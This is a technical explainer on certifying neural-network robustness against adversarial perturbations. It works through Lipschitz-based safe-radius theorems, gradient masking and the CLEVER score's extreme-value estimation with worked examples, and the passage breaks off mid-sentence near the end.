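# Certifying the robustness of neural networks: the CLEVER score and proven guarantees

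## What a certificate guarantees that attack tests do not

Research on certified robustness aims to prove, for a given classifier and input, that no small change to the input can alter the classifier's decision. The need for such proofs became clear around 2013, when two groups independently found that slight, deliberately chosen changes to an input make trained classifiers err. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) credit Biggio and colleagues with posing evasion as a security problem, and Szegedy and colleagues with showing that deep image classifiers can give different labels to two pictures that look the same to a person. For most of the years since, researchers have measured robustness by attacking networks and recording how often the attacks succeed. A certificate supports a stronger claim because it covers every possible change up to a stated size, including changes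 that no known attack would try.

### Margins, norms and the smallest harmful change

A classifier takes an input x (for an image, a list of d pixel values) and computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class. It predicts the class with the highest logit. If c is the predicted class and j is another class, the margin g(x) = f_c(x) − f_j(x) is how far c's logit exceeds j's. The prediction changes once the margin against any other class drops below zero.

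A perturbation δ is a change added to the input x, so the classifier receives x + δ. Its size depends on the norm used to measure it. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to all coordinates, the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any coordinate. For example, an ℓ∞ limit of 2/255 on an image lets an attacker change every pixel value at once, each by at most two steps on the usual 0–255 brightness scale.

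An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that the classifier's decision changes. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), which introduced the CLEVER score, defines an input's minimum adversarial distortion as the size of the smallest perturbation that produces an adversarial example.

For a linear classifier, this quantity has an exact formula. Suppose there are two input coordinates and two classes, and the margin has weights (3, 4) and equals 10 at a given input. A perturbation (δ₁, δ₂) changes the margin by 3δ₁ + 4δ₂, so an attacker has to bring that sum down to −10.

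- In ℓ2 the cheapest route runs straight against the weights. The perturbation (−1.2, −1.6) has length 2 and removes 3.6 + 6.4 = 10.
- In ℓ∞ the attacker may move both coordinates by the full allowance. Each unit of allowance removes 3 + 4 = 7, so the radius is 10/7, or about 1.43.
- In ℓ1 the total movement counts, and it pays to spend all of it on the coordinate with the larger weight. The radius is 10/4 = 2.5.

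Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, prove the general rule that the ℓp distance to a linear boundary is the margin divided by the ℓq norm of the weights, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. With more than two classes, the distance is the smallest result of this division across the rival classes.

Deep networks have no such formula. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) points out that finding the smallest harmful perturbation is typically a non-convex, intractable problem. Attacks and certificates bound its size instead. A successful attack gives an upper bound, because an adversarial example at distance 3 means the minimum is at most 3. A certificate gives a lower bound, the certified radius, within which no adversarial example exists.

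Both bounds can be correct and still loose. In the linear example, an attacker who changes only the first coordinate needs a perturbation of length 10/3, about 3.33. An analyst who overestimates the steepness of the margin as 7, when the ℓ2 norm of the weights is 5, certifies a radius of only 1.43. The true ℓ2 distance is 2, and better attacks and proofs bring the two bounds closer to it.

### Why a failed attack proves so little

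An attack that finds no adversarial example improves neither the upper bound nor the lower bound. The weakest test is random noise. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) considers a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault. Random noise is even less effective in high dimensions. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi show that, when the decision boundary is roughly flat near the input, random ℓ2 noise must be on the order of √d times as large as the worst-case perturbation to change the decision with appreciable probability, where d is the number of input coordinates. For a 32-by-32 colour image, which has 3,072 coordinates, √d is about 55.

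Serious attacks therefore search for adversarial examples, and most use the gradient, the list of rates at which the classification error changes with each input coordinate. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard method, takes many small steps that increase the error and moves the input back within the permitted distance whenever a step leaves it. Some models have gradients that give this search little useful information, without being any more robust. This is called gradient masking, and it can make PGD fail even when adversarial examples exist close to the original input.

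*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) measured how common this was among nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine papers argued for robustness against an attacker with full access to the network, and none offered a proof. Seven of the defences relied on obfuscated gradients, the paper's term for gradient masking that follows from a defence's design. New attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partially, within the threat model each defence's paper had set.

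Thermometer encoding, one of the defeated defences, shows how the illusion arises. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that on a ten-level scale 0.57 becomes five ones followed by five zeros. A tiny change to the pixel usually leaves that row unchanged, so the gradient with respect to the pixel disappears. Athalye and his co-authors kept the encoding for predictions but used a smooth approximation of it to compute gradients. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, this attack reduced the accuracy of a network defended by the encoding alone to 0%, at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1.

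The two defences that did not rely on obfuscation both used adversarial training, in which the network is trained on attacked inputs. The same authors could not push the accuracy of either defence below what had been claimed for it. The better known of the two kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attacks at the 0.031 limit. That figure, too, is only an upper bound on the share of images for which the network is robust.

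Nine papers from one conference are a small sample, but the problem has recurred. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) reports that many models researchers had thought reliable did significantly worse under AutoAttack, a standardised set of complementary attacks. Masking can also arise without a deliberate defence. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports zero gradients in ordinary networks trained to read ballot marks, and traces them to the limited precision of floating-point arithmetic in models that had become maximally confident.

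*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes testing an attack by altering the defence so that it is vulnerable by construction and then running the attack on it. If the attack misses the adversarial examples known to exist there, its failure on the unaltered defence is not evidence of robustness. Passing this check makes an evaluation more credible but does not prove robustness, because no number of failed attacks can show that every attack will fail.

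### Four kinds of statement

Published robustness figures look alike on the page, but they rest on very different grounds.

| Kind of statement | How one obtains it | What it establishes about the minimum adversarial distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic proof | Compute guaranteed limits on the margin over all permitted perturbations | It is larger than the stated radius, provided the proof and the software are correct |
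| Guarantee with a stated error probability | Sample the model's answers under random noise and apply a theorem | The same, except that the procedure may issue a false certificate with a small probability fixed in advance |
| Statistical estimate of a bound | Estimate, from samples, a quantity that a theorem requires exactly | Nothing with certainty: the estimate may exceed the true value |
| Attack result | Search for an adversarial example | After a success, it is at most the size found; after a failure, nothing |

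*SoK*, a survey of the field by Li, Xie and Li (2020), defines the error probability α in the second row through the inputs that an attacker can break. A probabilistic method must decline to certify any such input with probability at least 1 − α, for example 99.9%, and its randomness must be independent of the input. An α of 0.001 therefore means that the method wrongly certifies such an input with probability at most 0.1%, not that one perturbation in a thousand gets through.

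The CLEVER score belongs in the third row. Weng and colleagues prove a lower bound that depends on how fast the margin can change near the input, then estimate that rate from sampled gradients. They describe the score as an estimate of the lower bound, and it has no α.

### Verification at a fixed radius

Many proof methods take a radius ε and return a yes-or-no answer. Li, Xie and Li frame the problem as finding the lowest margin that any perturbation of size up to ε can produce. If that minimum is positive against every rival class, no such perturbation can change the decision, and the method certifies the input at ε.

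In the linear example, the lowest margin within ℓ2 distance ε is 10 − 5ε. At ε = 1.5 it is 2.5, so the input is certified. At ε = 2.5 it is −2.5, and the perturbation that produces this margin is a counterexample. An analyst who uses 7 in place of 5 gets 10 − 10.5 = −0.5 at ε = 1.5 and cannot certify the input, even though no adversarial example exists within that distance.

That analyst's method is sound and incomplete. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) calls an algorithm sound if it never certifies a false property. A sound robustness verifier therefore never certifies an input that someone can attack within the radius. Given enough time, a complete method produces either a proof or a counterexample in every case. When an incomplete method returns "not verified", the input may be vulnerable or the bound may be too loose. One can also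 use a complete verifier to approximate the minimum adversarial distortion by repeating the query at different radii and halving the remaining interval each time.

To summarise a whole test set, researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and the method certifies at a stated radius. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on the share of inputs that are both correct and robust, and accuracy under attack is an upper bound on the same share. The gap can be enormous. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, compares two networks with the same architecture on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255:

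| Training | Accuracy, unmodified images | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy (first 500 test images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 88.23% | 73.26% | 1.2% |
| Training for certification | 81.55% | 70.71% | 64.4% |

The two networks' accuracies under attack differ by less than three points. With up to 600 seconds per image, the verifier could prove almost nothing about the first network, so its true robust accuracy may lie anywhere from about 1% to 73%. The low certified figure shows how hard the network is to verify and is not evidence that an attacker would succeed. The second network's interval is only about six points wide, but its ordinary accuracy is nearly seven points lower. The widths are approximate because the certified figures come from a smaller set of images.

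### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate establishes that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. Brau and colleagues note that if a model is confidently wrong about an input, the certificate guarantees that it stays wrong throughout the neighbourhood. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the extreme case of a classifier that returns the same class for everything. Every input receives a certificate, but the classifier is useless. They add that an input an attacker has already altered can also receive a certificate. A certificate bounds the distance to the nearest change of class, and in deployment there is no true label to check the prediction against.

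Cullen and colleagues conclude that certificates may provide more "security theater" than security. They respond to the argument that partial protection is still protection by saying that the word "guarantee" encourages users to neglect other safeguards. Their objection concerns how people present and use certificates, and doesn't invalidate the mathematical statement. Certified accuracy avoids part of the problem by counting only correct predictions, but it can be measured only on test data with known labels.

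The choice of norm also limits the guarantee. A certificate in one norm carries over to another, but the guarantee is often much weaker. Cullen and colleagues give a conversion in which an ℓ2 radius r guarantees only r/√d in ℓ∞. On a 32-by-32 colour image, an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 thus protects against changes of up to about 0.009 per pixel value, a little over 2/255. Many real changes fall outside any small ball in these norms. Rotating a photograph by a few degrees can change many pixels substantially, even though a person can still easily see what it shows. Carlini and colleagues accept that ℓp limits match real threats poorly, but defend their use on the narrower ground that a model that fails under such limits will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

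Finally, a certificate applies only to the input it was computed for. Carlini and colleagues contrast this with cryptography, where a proof covers the whole algorithm. A certified accuracy of 64% on test images is therefore only a sample-based estimate for future images, and a poor one if they differ from the test set. An operator can also compute a certificate for each new input, which takes little computation with some methods. If an incomplete method fails to certify an input, the input may still be safe, and the operator has to decide on other grounds how to handle it.

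## Deriving a safe radius from the margin and the Lipschitz constant

For a linear classifier, the distance to the decision boundary is the margin divided by a norm of the weights. The theorem behind CLEVER uses a similar division for deep networks. The slope of a deep network's margin varies from one input to the next, so the theorem divides the margin by its steepest slope instead.

A large margin does not by itself guarantee robustness. Multiplying every logit by ten makes every margin ten times larger, but the same perturbations still change the decision because the slopes also grow tenfold. Brau and colleagues note that an ordinary network can have a much larger margin at an input than a network with a small, known Lipschitz constant, yet a much smaller perturbation can change its decision.

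### The theorem and its proof

The Lipschitz constant of a function g on a region, for changes measured in the ℓp norm, is the smallest number L such that

|g(x) − g(y)| ≤ L · ‖x − y‖p

for every two points x and y in the region. If g is differentiable and the region is convex, L equals the largest ℓq norm that the gradient of g reaches there, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The ℓq norm is the dual of the ℓp norm, and the ℓq norm of the gradient measures how much an attacker can gain per unit of ℓp movement. A small perturbation δ changes g by roughly the sum of each gradient entry times the matching coordinate of δ. By Hölder's inequality, that sum is at most ‖∇g‖q · ‖δ‖p, and some δ of any given size reaches this bound. As in the linear example, an ℓ∞ limit on the attacker pairs with the ℓ1 norm of the gradient, and an ℓ1 limit pairs with its ℓ∞ norm, while an ℓ2 limit pairs with the ℓ2 norm because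 that norm is its own dual.

Now let c be the class that the network predicts at an input x₀. For each rival class j, let g_j be the margin of c over j, and let L_j be the Lipschitz constant of g_j. The theorem, in the form that Weng and colleagues give it, is that the decision cannot change as long as

‖δ‖p ≤ min over j ≠ c of g_j(x₀) / L_j.

The proof takes three steps.

1. Apply the Lipschitz inequality to the points x₀ + δ and x₀. The margin changes by at most L_j · ‖δ‖p.
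2. In the worst case the whole change is a loss, so g_j(x₀ + δ) ≥ g_j(x₀) − L_j · ‖δ‖p.
3. The right-hand side stays at or above zero while ‖δ‖p ≤ g_j(x₀) / L_j. Taking the smallest of these limits over all rivals keeps every margin at or above zero at the same time.

If the perturbation δ is exactly as large as the limit, a margin can reach zero, which means two classes tie. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, avoid such ties by requiring ‖δ‖p to be strictly smaller than the limit.

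When the input has a single coordinate, the argument can be drawn on a graph of g. Two straight lines through the point (x₀, g(x₀)), with slopes L and −L, form a double cone that opens to the left and right. The graph of g can curve inside the cone but cannot leave it, because that would require a slope steeper than L. The lower edge of the cone reaches zero at a distance of g(x₀)/L from x₀, so g cannot reach zero any closer to x₀.

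The class that limits the safe radius is not always the runner-up. Suppose the runner-up's logit is 2 below the top logit and this margin has Lipschitz constant L = 1, while another class's logit is 5 below and its margin has L = 10. Dividing each margin by its L gives a radius of 2 for the runner-up but only 0.5 for the other class.

L_j is the Lipschitz constant of the difference between two logits, not of either logit alone. If one logit rises at a rate of 100 and the other at 99, their difference changes at a rate of only 1. Adding the separate rates would give a constant of 199 and a radius 199 times too small. Following Hein and Andriushchenko, Weng and colleagues call the constant of the difference the cross-Lipschitz constant, which is the source of the "C" and "L" in CLEVER. If only one constant L is known for the full vector of logits, the theorem still applies, but the radius may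 be smaller. Luo and colleagues show that, with the ℓ2 norm at both input and output, each margin then has a constant of at most √2 · L.

### What the 2018 paper added

Hein and Andriushchenko published the bound in 2017 for classifiers with continuously differentiable logits. They write the change in the margin as an integral of the gradient along the straight line from x₀ to x₀ + δ. Hölder's inequality bounds the integrand at each point, and the largest gradient norm in the surrounding region then bounds the whole integral.

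Weng and colleagues start from the Lipschitz inequality and only need to rearrange it, which makes their proof shorter and more intuitive. They still rely on Hölder's inequality to link L to the gradient norm, a result they take from earlier research on global optimisation.

Their more useful addition is the extension to ReLU networks. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) computes max(0, z), so it leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Its graph has a kink at zero, where it has no gradient, so the 2017 theorem does not cover networks built from it. Weng and colleagues replace the gradient norm with the largest one-sided directional derivative. A one-sided directional derivative is the rate at which the function starts to change when the input moves in a given direction, and it exists even at a kink.

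The proof that the inequality still holds also uses the straight line between two inputs x and y. A network has finitely many units, and therefore finitely many combinations of active and inactive units, so the line crosses finitely many kinks. Between consecutive kinks, the function is differentiable along the line, so by the mean value theorem it changes by at most L times the length of that piece. Adding up the pieces bounds the total change by L · ‖x − y‖p, and the rest of the proof is unchanged.

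### A network small enough to check by hand

Consider a classifier with two inputs, two classes and the margin

g(x) = 3 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

At x₀ = (0.5, 0) both units output 0.5, so g = 2. Suppose the attacker may change each coordinate by up to ε, which is an ℓ∞ limit.

The quickest way to bound L is to multiply the layers' norms. For ℓ∞ changes, the norm of the first layer is the largest sum of absolute weights feeding any one unit, which is 1 + 1 = 2. The ReLUs contribute a factor of 1 because their slope never exceeds 1. The output layer subtracts both units, so its norm is also 2. The product is L = 4, and the certified radius is 2/4 = 0.5.

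The gradient shows that this is too pessimistic. The network has four linear regions, one for each combination of active and inactive units:

| Active units | Margin g | Gradient | ℓ1 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 3 − 2x₁ | (−2, 0) | 2 |
| First only | 3 − x₁ − x₂ | (−1, −1) | 2 |
| Second only | 3 − x₁ + x₂ | (−1, 1) | 2 |
| Neither | 3 | (0, 0) | 0 |

The true constant is therefore 2, and the certified radius doubles to 1. Moving x₁ from 0.5 to 1.5 brings the margin to zero, so 1 is also the minimum adversarial distortion, and no method can certify a larger radius at this input.

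The product of layer norms is too large because it combines two worst cases that cannot happen together. A change of (ε, ε) moves the input to the first unit by 2ε and leaves the second alone, while (ε, −ε) does the reverse. The product would be right only if both units could move by 2ε at once. But |δ₁ + δ₂| + |δ₁ − δ₂| equals twice the larger of |δ₁| and |δ₂|, so the two movements never add up to more than 2ε. How much the product overestimates also depends on the norm. In ℓ2, each layer of this network has a norm of √2, and their product, 2, is the exact Lipschitz constant.

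### Searching only near the input

An attacker limited to a small perturbation never reaches most of the input space, so steep slopes far from x₀ are irrelevant. The local version of the theorem takes L_j to be the largest gradient norm within ℓp distance R of x₀ and guarantees the decision for

‖δ‖p ≤ min { min over j ≠ c of g_j(x₀) / L_j , R }.

Without the cap at R, the formula can give a radius that is too large. At the input (−1, 0), neither unit of the small network is active and g = 3. Both units stay inactive within an ℓ∞ distance of 0.5, so the gradient is zero throughout that region. Dividing 3 by zero would suggest an infinite safe radius, yet the perturbation (2, 2) leads to the point (1, 2), where the margin is zero. A Lipschitz constant measured within 0.5 of the input doesn't bound the slopes further out, so it can support a radius of at most 0.5.

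The guarantee holds for every R, so Hein and Andriushchenko use binary search to find the R that gives the largest radius. Raising R lifts the cap on the radius, but it can also bring steeper slopes into the region. At (−1, 0), an R of 1.5 or more brings in the slope of 2 and certifies a radius of 3/2 = 1.5, compared with a true distance of 2. For images, the search can also leave out points whose pixel values fall outside the permitted range, because they aren't valid inputs.

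Hein and Andriushchenko had a further reason for preferring local constants. An ideal robust classifier would be nearly flat across large regions, with sharp transitions between the classes. Those transitions would determine its global constant, so the resulting radius would be tiny even for inputs deep inside a flat region. A local constant can be smaller for such inputs, which gives a larger radius.

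They measured the difference on networks with a single hidden layer of 1,024 units, trained without regularisation or with one of three kinds. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the radius from the global constant averaged between 21% and 69% of the radius from the local one. On CIFAR-10 it averaged between 13% and 24%, so the local constant gave guarantees up to about eight times as large. The global constant was faster to use, since it only has to be calculated once for all inputs.

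Global bounds get looser as networks get deeper. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (Petersen and Zech, 2025) gives a bound for ℓ∞ changes in which every layer of weights contributes a factor equal to the largest weight times the greatest width. With weights of up to 0.1 and layers 100 units wide, that factor is 10, so ten layers give a bound of ten billion. The actual slopes near a given input may be far smaller. Some architectures have no finite global constant. Luo and colleagues report this for standard self-attention, the component transformer networks use to relate the parts of a sequence to one another. Its sensitivity grows with the size of the input, so a bound can be finite only if it is restricted to a region.

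Hein and Andriushchenko concluded that global Lipschitz constants would be too coarse to be useful for deep networks. This is true of networks trained in the ordinary way, but designers can instead constrain every layer so that the global ℓ2 constant of the whole network is at most 1. Any margin can then shrink at a rate of at most √2. Brau and colleagues caution that training must also enlarge the margins, because otherwise the certified radii are correct but close to zero.

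### Allowing for curvature

Even with the exact local Lipschitz constant, the first-order bound can underestimate the safe radius, because it assumes that the margin shrinks along the attacker's entire path at the steepest rate found anywhere in the region. The slope at the input may be much gentler. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, derived an alternative bound that uses the slope at the input and a limit on how fast that slope can change. It requires a twice-differentiable network, such as one with tanh or softplus activations, so it does not apply to ReLU networks.

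Their starting point is the second-order expansion of the margin over one chosen rival class. For some s between 0 and 1,

g(x₀ + δ) = g(x₀) + ∇g(x₀)·δ + ½ δᵀH(x₀ + sδ)δ,

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. The bound needs three quantities:

- γ is the margin at the input, g(x₀).
- b is the ℓq norm of the gradient at the input.
- a is the largest norm of the Hessian within distance R of the input, where the norm of H is the greatest ℓq length that Hv can have when v has ℓp length 1.

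The paper defines b with the ℓp norm, but applying Hölder's inequality in the proof gives the ℓq norm. The two norms are the same in ℓ2, the only case the paper tests.

If both correction terms work against the classifier as strongly as they can, the margin is still at least

γ − b‖δ‖p − ½a‖δ‖p².

Setting this expression to zero and solving the quadratic equation gives the certified radius

(−b + √(b² + 2aγ)) / a,

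again capped at R. As a approaches zero, the formula approaches γ/b, the exact distance for a linear margin.

A one-dimensional example shows how much the extra term can enlarge the certified radius. Let g(t) = 2 − t − t² with the input at t = 0. Then γ = 2, b = 1 and a = 2, and the radius is (−1 + √9)/2 = 1, which is where the margin reaches zero. The steepest slope within distance R is 1 + 2R, so the first-order bound is the smaller of 2/(1 + 2R) and R. Its largest value over R is about 0.78.

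High curvature can also make the second-order bound weaker than the first-order bound. Suppose the slope is 1 at the input and never exceeds 1, but the curvature reaches 100 at some point in the region. With a margin of 2, the first-order bound certifies a radius of 2. The second-order bound certifies only 0.19, because it is calculated as if the slope kept growing at the maximum rate along the whole path.

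Weng and colleagues compared the two bounds in ℓ2 on a seven-layer convolutional network with tanh activations, which classified 72.6% of CIFAR validation images correctly. Because they estimated both L and a from random samples (the same number for each), the figures below are scores, not certificates. For every image they chose three rival classes: the runner-up, a random class and the class the network considered least likely. The last column gives the average size of the perturbations found by the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest ℓ2 change that produces the chosen class.

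| Rival class | Average first-order score | Average second-order score | Images with the higher second-order score | Average attack distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runner-up | 0.024 | 0.026 | 82% | 0.101 |
| Random | 0.049 | 0.036 | 24% | 0.264 |
| Least likely | 0.057 | 0.051 | 46% | 0.310 |

The paper concludes that the two scores usually stay close. The averages in the first and last rows support this, but the scores for individual images differed far more. Against the runner-up class, the second-order score was on average 58% higher on the images where it was the higher of the two, and the first-order score was 77% higher on the rest. Neither bound is better in general. The second-order bound did best against the runner-up class, where the scores were lowest and attacks would probably be easiest.

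Two valid lower bounds can be combined by keeping the larger one for each image. Doing the same with estimates is risky, because the larger score may be the one for which L or a was underestimated.

All the average scores were below the average attack distortion by factors of roughly four to seven. The bounds could be loose, the attack could have missed smaller perturbations, or both, and the comparison does not show which.

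### Only an overestimate of L is safe

Errors in L have very different consequences depending on their direction. In the small network, the overestimate of 4 halved the radius but left the guarantee true. Had an analyst used L = 1, the formula would have returned a radius of 2 at the input (0.5, 0), where a change of size 1 already brings the margin to zero. The authors of the theorem do not need an exact L, only one that is not too small. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*

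 (2026) makes the requirement explicit: sound certification needs an upper bound on the network's sensitivity.

Even the simple product of layer norms can be underestimated. In ℓ2, the norm of a layer is the largest singular value of its weight matrix, and the standard way to compute it is power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and its transpose. The result approaches the true value from below, so stopping early gives a norm that is slightly too small.

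Hein and Andriushchenko derived a true upper bound on the local Lipschitz constant, but only for networks with one hidden layer. Within ℓ2 distance R of the input, the value entering a hidden unit can change by at most R times the length of that unit's weight vector. Their smooth activation function gets steeper as its input grows, so the two ends of this range give the unit's lowest and highest possible slopes. The squared gradient norm is a sum over pairs of units, and using the highest slopes in the positive terms and the lowest in the negative ones gives an upper bound on it. With more layers, almost every path through the network has to be handled separately, and the amount of computation grows rapidly.

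Calculating a gradient at one point takes little computation in a network of any depth. Finding the largest gradient norm in a whole region is much harder, since the images that Weng and colleagues used from ImageNet, a large photograph collection, have 150,528 coordinates. The norm of each calculated gradient gives only a lower bound on L, whereas the theorem requires an upper bound. CLEVER estimates the maximum from a sample of these norms, so it can underestimate L and overstate the safe radius. If the estimate of L is 20% too low, the radius is 25% too large, unless the cap at R limits it.

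## Computing the CLEVER score step by step

To compute a CLEVER score, a program samples random points near an input, measures the slope of the margin at each one, and uses these slopes to estimate L, the steepest slope in the region. The largest sampled slope is the simplest estimate, but it is less than L unless one of the points lands where the slope is steepest.

### Why more samples help so little

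The shortfall depends on how rare the steep points are. Suppose the gradient norm in some region never exceeds L = 10, and the chance that a random point has a norm within t of this limit is (t/10)^k. If k = 1, all norms between 0 and 10 are equally likely, and the largest of 1,024 draws typically comes within 0.01 of the limit. If k = 10, steep points are much rarer, and the largest of 1,024 draws is typically about 5.2. Drawing 500 times as many points raises it only to about 7.4. For a margin of 2, a maximum of 7.4 gives a radius of 0.27, but the true constant of 10 supports only 0.20. Getting within 10% of L would take about seven billion draws.

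Steep points are hard to hit by random sampling in high dimensions. In ten dimensions, a ball with half the radius of another has 1/1,024 of its volume, so about one draw in 1,024 would land in a steep region of that size. In the 784 dimensions of an MNIST image, practically none would. Weng and colleagues acknowledge that plain sampling may need very many points and that nobody knows how close the sampled maximum is to the true one.

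A directed search can find steep points faster than random draws. Luo and colleagues use an optimiser to move a point towards larger gradient norms, and check the Lipschitz constants of common activation functions this way. The search can stop at a local peak, so its result may also be too small. It also needs second derivatives, which are zero inside each linear region of a ReLU network because the gradient is constant there. The optimiser then has no direction to follow.

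### Estimating the limit from many maxima

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest and smallest values in a sample. Hydrologists use it to estimate floods higher than any on record. Similarly, CLEVER draws many separate batches of points, keeps the largest gradient norm from each, and estimates the norm's upper limit from the distribution of these maxima.

Let F(y) be the probability that a single draw is at most y. The largest of n independent draws is at most y with probability F(y)ⁿ. As n grows, this distribution concentrates at the top end of the range, so we shift and rescale it to study its shape. According to the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, if constants aₙ > 0 and bₙ exist for which F(aₙy + bₙ)ⁿ approaches a distribution that is not concentrated on one value, that limit belongs to one of three families.

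| Family | Probability that the maximum is at most y | Upper limit | Typical source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel | exp{−exp[−(y − a)/b]} | None | Normal distribution |
| Fréchet | exp{−[(y − a)/b]^(−k)} for y above a, otherwise 0 | None | Distributions with heavy tails |
| Reverse Weibull | exp{−[(a − y)/b]^k} for y below a, otherwise 1 | a | Uniform distribution |

The parameter a sets the location, b the scale and k the shape. Only the reverse Weibull family has a finite right end point, and that end point is a.

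Gradient norms within the region cannot exceed L, so Weng and colleagues fit the reverse Weibull family and use the fitted end point as their estimate of L. A bounded quantity can still have a Gumbel limit if values near its upper end are rare enough, so they also test the fit on data.

In the example with k = 10, the maxima of batches of 1,024 draws almost exactly follow a reverse Weibull distribution with end point 10, scale 5 and shape 10. Five hundred such maxima would range from about 4.0 to about 7.4. A good fit can estimate an end point near 10 from how the maxima thin out towards the top of that range. This estimate extrapolates well beyond the data, so it depends heavily on the choice of distribution family.

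In 1996, Wood and Zhang applied extreme value theory to the Lipschitz constants of functions of one variable, using the slopes between pairs of sampled points. Weng and colleagues sample the gradient norm directly, which gives the slope in the steepest direction at each point and suits functions with many inputs.

### The algorithm

The basic version computes a targeted score, which concerns changes that turn the predicted class c into one chosen class j.

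1. Choose the norm p for measuring perturbations, the target class j and the radius R of the region. Choose also the number of batches, N_b, and the number of points in each batch, N_s. The choice of p fixes the dual norm q for the gradients.
2. Draw N_s points uniformly and independently from the ℓp ball of radius R around the input x₀.
3. At each point, compute the gradient of the margin g = f_c − f_j and take its ℓq norm. Backpropagation, which applies the chain rule backwards through the layers, yields all entries of the gradient in one pass.
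4. Keep the largest norm in the batch and discard the rest.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are N_b maxima.
6. Fit the reverse Weibull distribution by maximum likelihood, that is, find the values of a, b and k that make the observed maxima most probable.
7. Divide the margin g(x₀) by the fitted end point a. The score is the result or R, whichever is smaller.

An untargeted score covers a change to any other class. To compute it, the program runs the whole procedure once for each of those classes and takes the smallest result.

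A reverse Weibull distribution has zero probability above its end point. The fitted end point therefore can't be smaller than the largest norm in the sample, so the score can't be higher than the one from plain sampling. The score can still be too high, since the fitted end point may lie anywhere between the largest sampled norm and L.

For the two-unit network from the previous section, the margin is g(x) = 3 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), which equals 2 at the input (0.5, 0). The ℓ∞ ball of radius R = 1 around this input is a square. The gradient has an ℓ1 norm of 0 in one sixteenth of the square and 2 everywhere else, so practically every batch has a maximum of 2. Dividing the margin by 2 gives a score of 1, which is the true minimum adversarial distortion. Because the maxima are all identical, the reverse Weibull fit fails, but no extrapolation is necessary.

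Weng and colleagues analyse this situation in an appendix. In a network with d inputs and one hidden layer of U ReLUs, each unit splits the input space in two along a flat boundary, and the gradient is constant within each resulting region. The number of regions is at most the sum of the binomial coefficients "U choose i" for i from 0 to d. With two inputs, the maximum is 4 regions for two units and 7 for three. The probability of drawing a given gradient norm is the fraction of the ball's volume where the gradient has that norm.

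The gradient norm of such a network can thus take only finitely many values. With enough draws, a batch is certain to include the largest value, so the theorem's smooth limiting distributions don't strictly apply. Networks of realistic size have so many regions that the distribution of the maxima can look continuous, and the fitted curve then serves as an approximation.

Two terms in the 2018 paper can mislead anyone who implements the method. In their algorithm listing, Weng and colleagues label N_b the "batch size", but it is the number of batches, as they correctly state in the text, and the outer loop runs N_b times. When they report running times, they use "sample" to mean a whole batch of 1,024 points.

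### Choosing the settings

#### Logits or probabilities

Most classifiers end by converting their logits into probabilities with the softmax function. Logits and probabilities rank the classes in the same order, so the theorem works with either, but probabilities are a poor choice for CLEVER. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018) describes a software library whose version of CLEVER takes the gradients of the logits.

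Consider two classes with a logit margin of 20 that changes at a constant rate of 10 in the steepest direction. Dividing the margin by this rate gives a radius of 2, which is exactly the distance to the decision boundary. The difference between the two probabilities is almost 1 at the input, and its slope peaks at 5 on the boundary. Using probabilities instead of logits therefore gives a radius of only 0.2, even with the exact Lipschitz constant.

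Sampling can produce a far worse error in the opposite direction. The softmax function is so flat at the input that the slope of the probability difference there is about 0.00000004. If no sampled point is much closer to the boundary than the input is, the formula gives a radius of more than 20 million before the cap at R is applied.

#### The radius R

Weng and colleagues set R = 5 in all their experiments. If a score equals R, the cap determined it, and a larger R may give a higher score. The cap has no practical effect on ℓ∞ scores, since pixel values in these experiments can change by at most 1.

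The choice of R also determines where the slopes are measured, because in high dimensions almost all of a ball's volume lies near its surface. For a CIFAR-10 image, with its 3,072 coordinates, only about one draw in 25 trillion would land within 0.99R of the image. With R = 5, practically every measured slope comes from a point almost exactly 5 away from the image, even if the resulting score is well below 1. The published listing has no step that excludes points with impossible pixel values.

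A smaller R brings the sampled points closer to the input but lowers the cap on the score. Hein and Andriushchenko's search for the best R is risky when L is estimated, because it can select a radius where the estimate is too low.

#### The target class

For each image, Weng and colleagues computed targeted scores for the runner-up, a random class and the least likely class. They computed untargeted scores only for MNIST and CIFAR-10, because an untargeted score takes one run for every class other than the predicted one. That is nine runs per image for these datasets, which have ten classes, and 999 for ImageNet, which has 1,000.

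GitHub's *CLEVER* page, which holds the authors' code, recommends the runner-up's score as a rough substitute when there are many classes, because the runner-up is usually among the easiest classes to reach. The page gives an example for a photograph of a bustard and a 50-layer network, ResNet-50:

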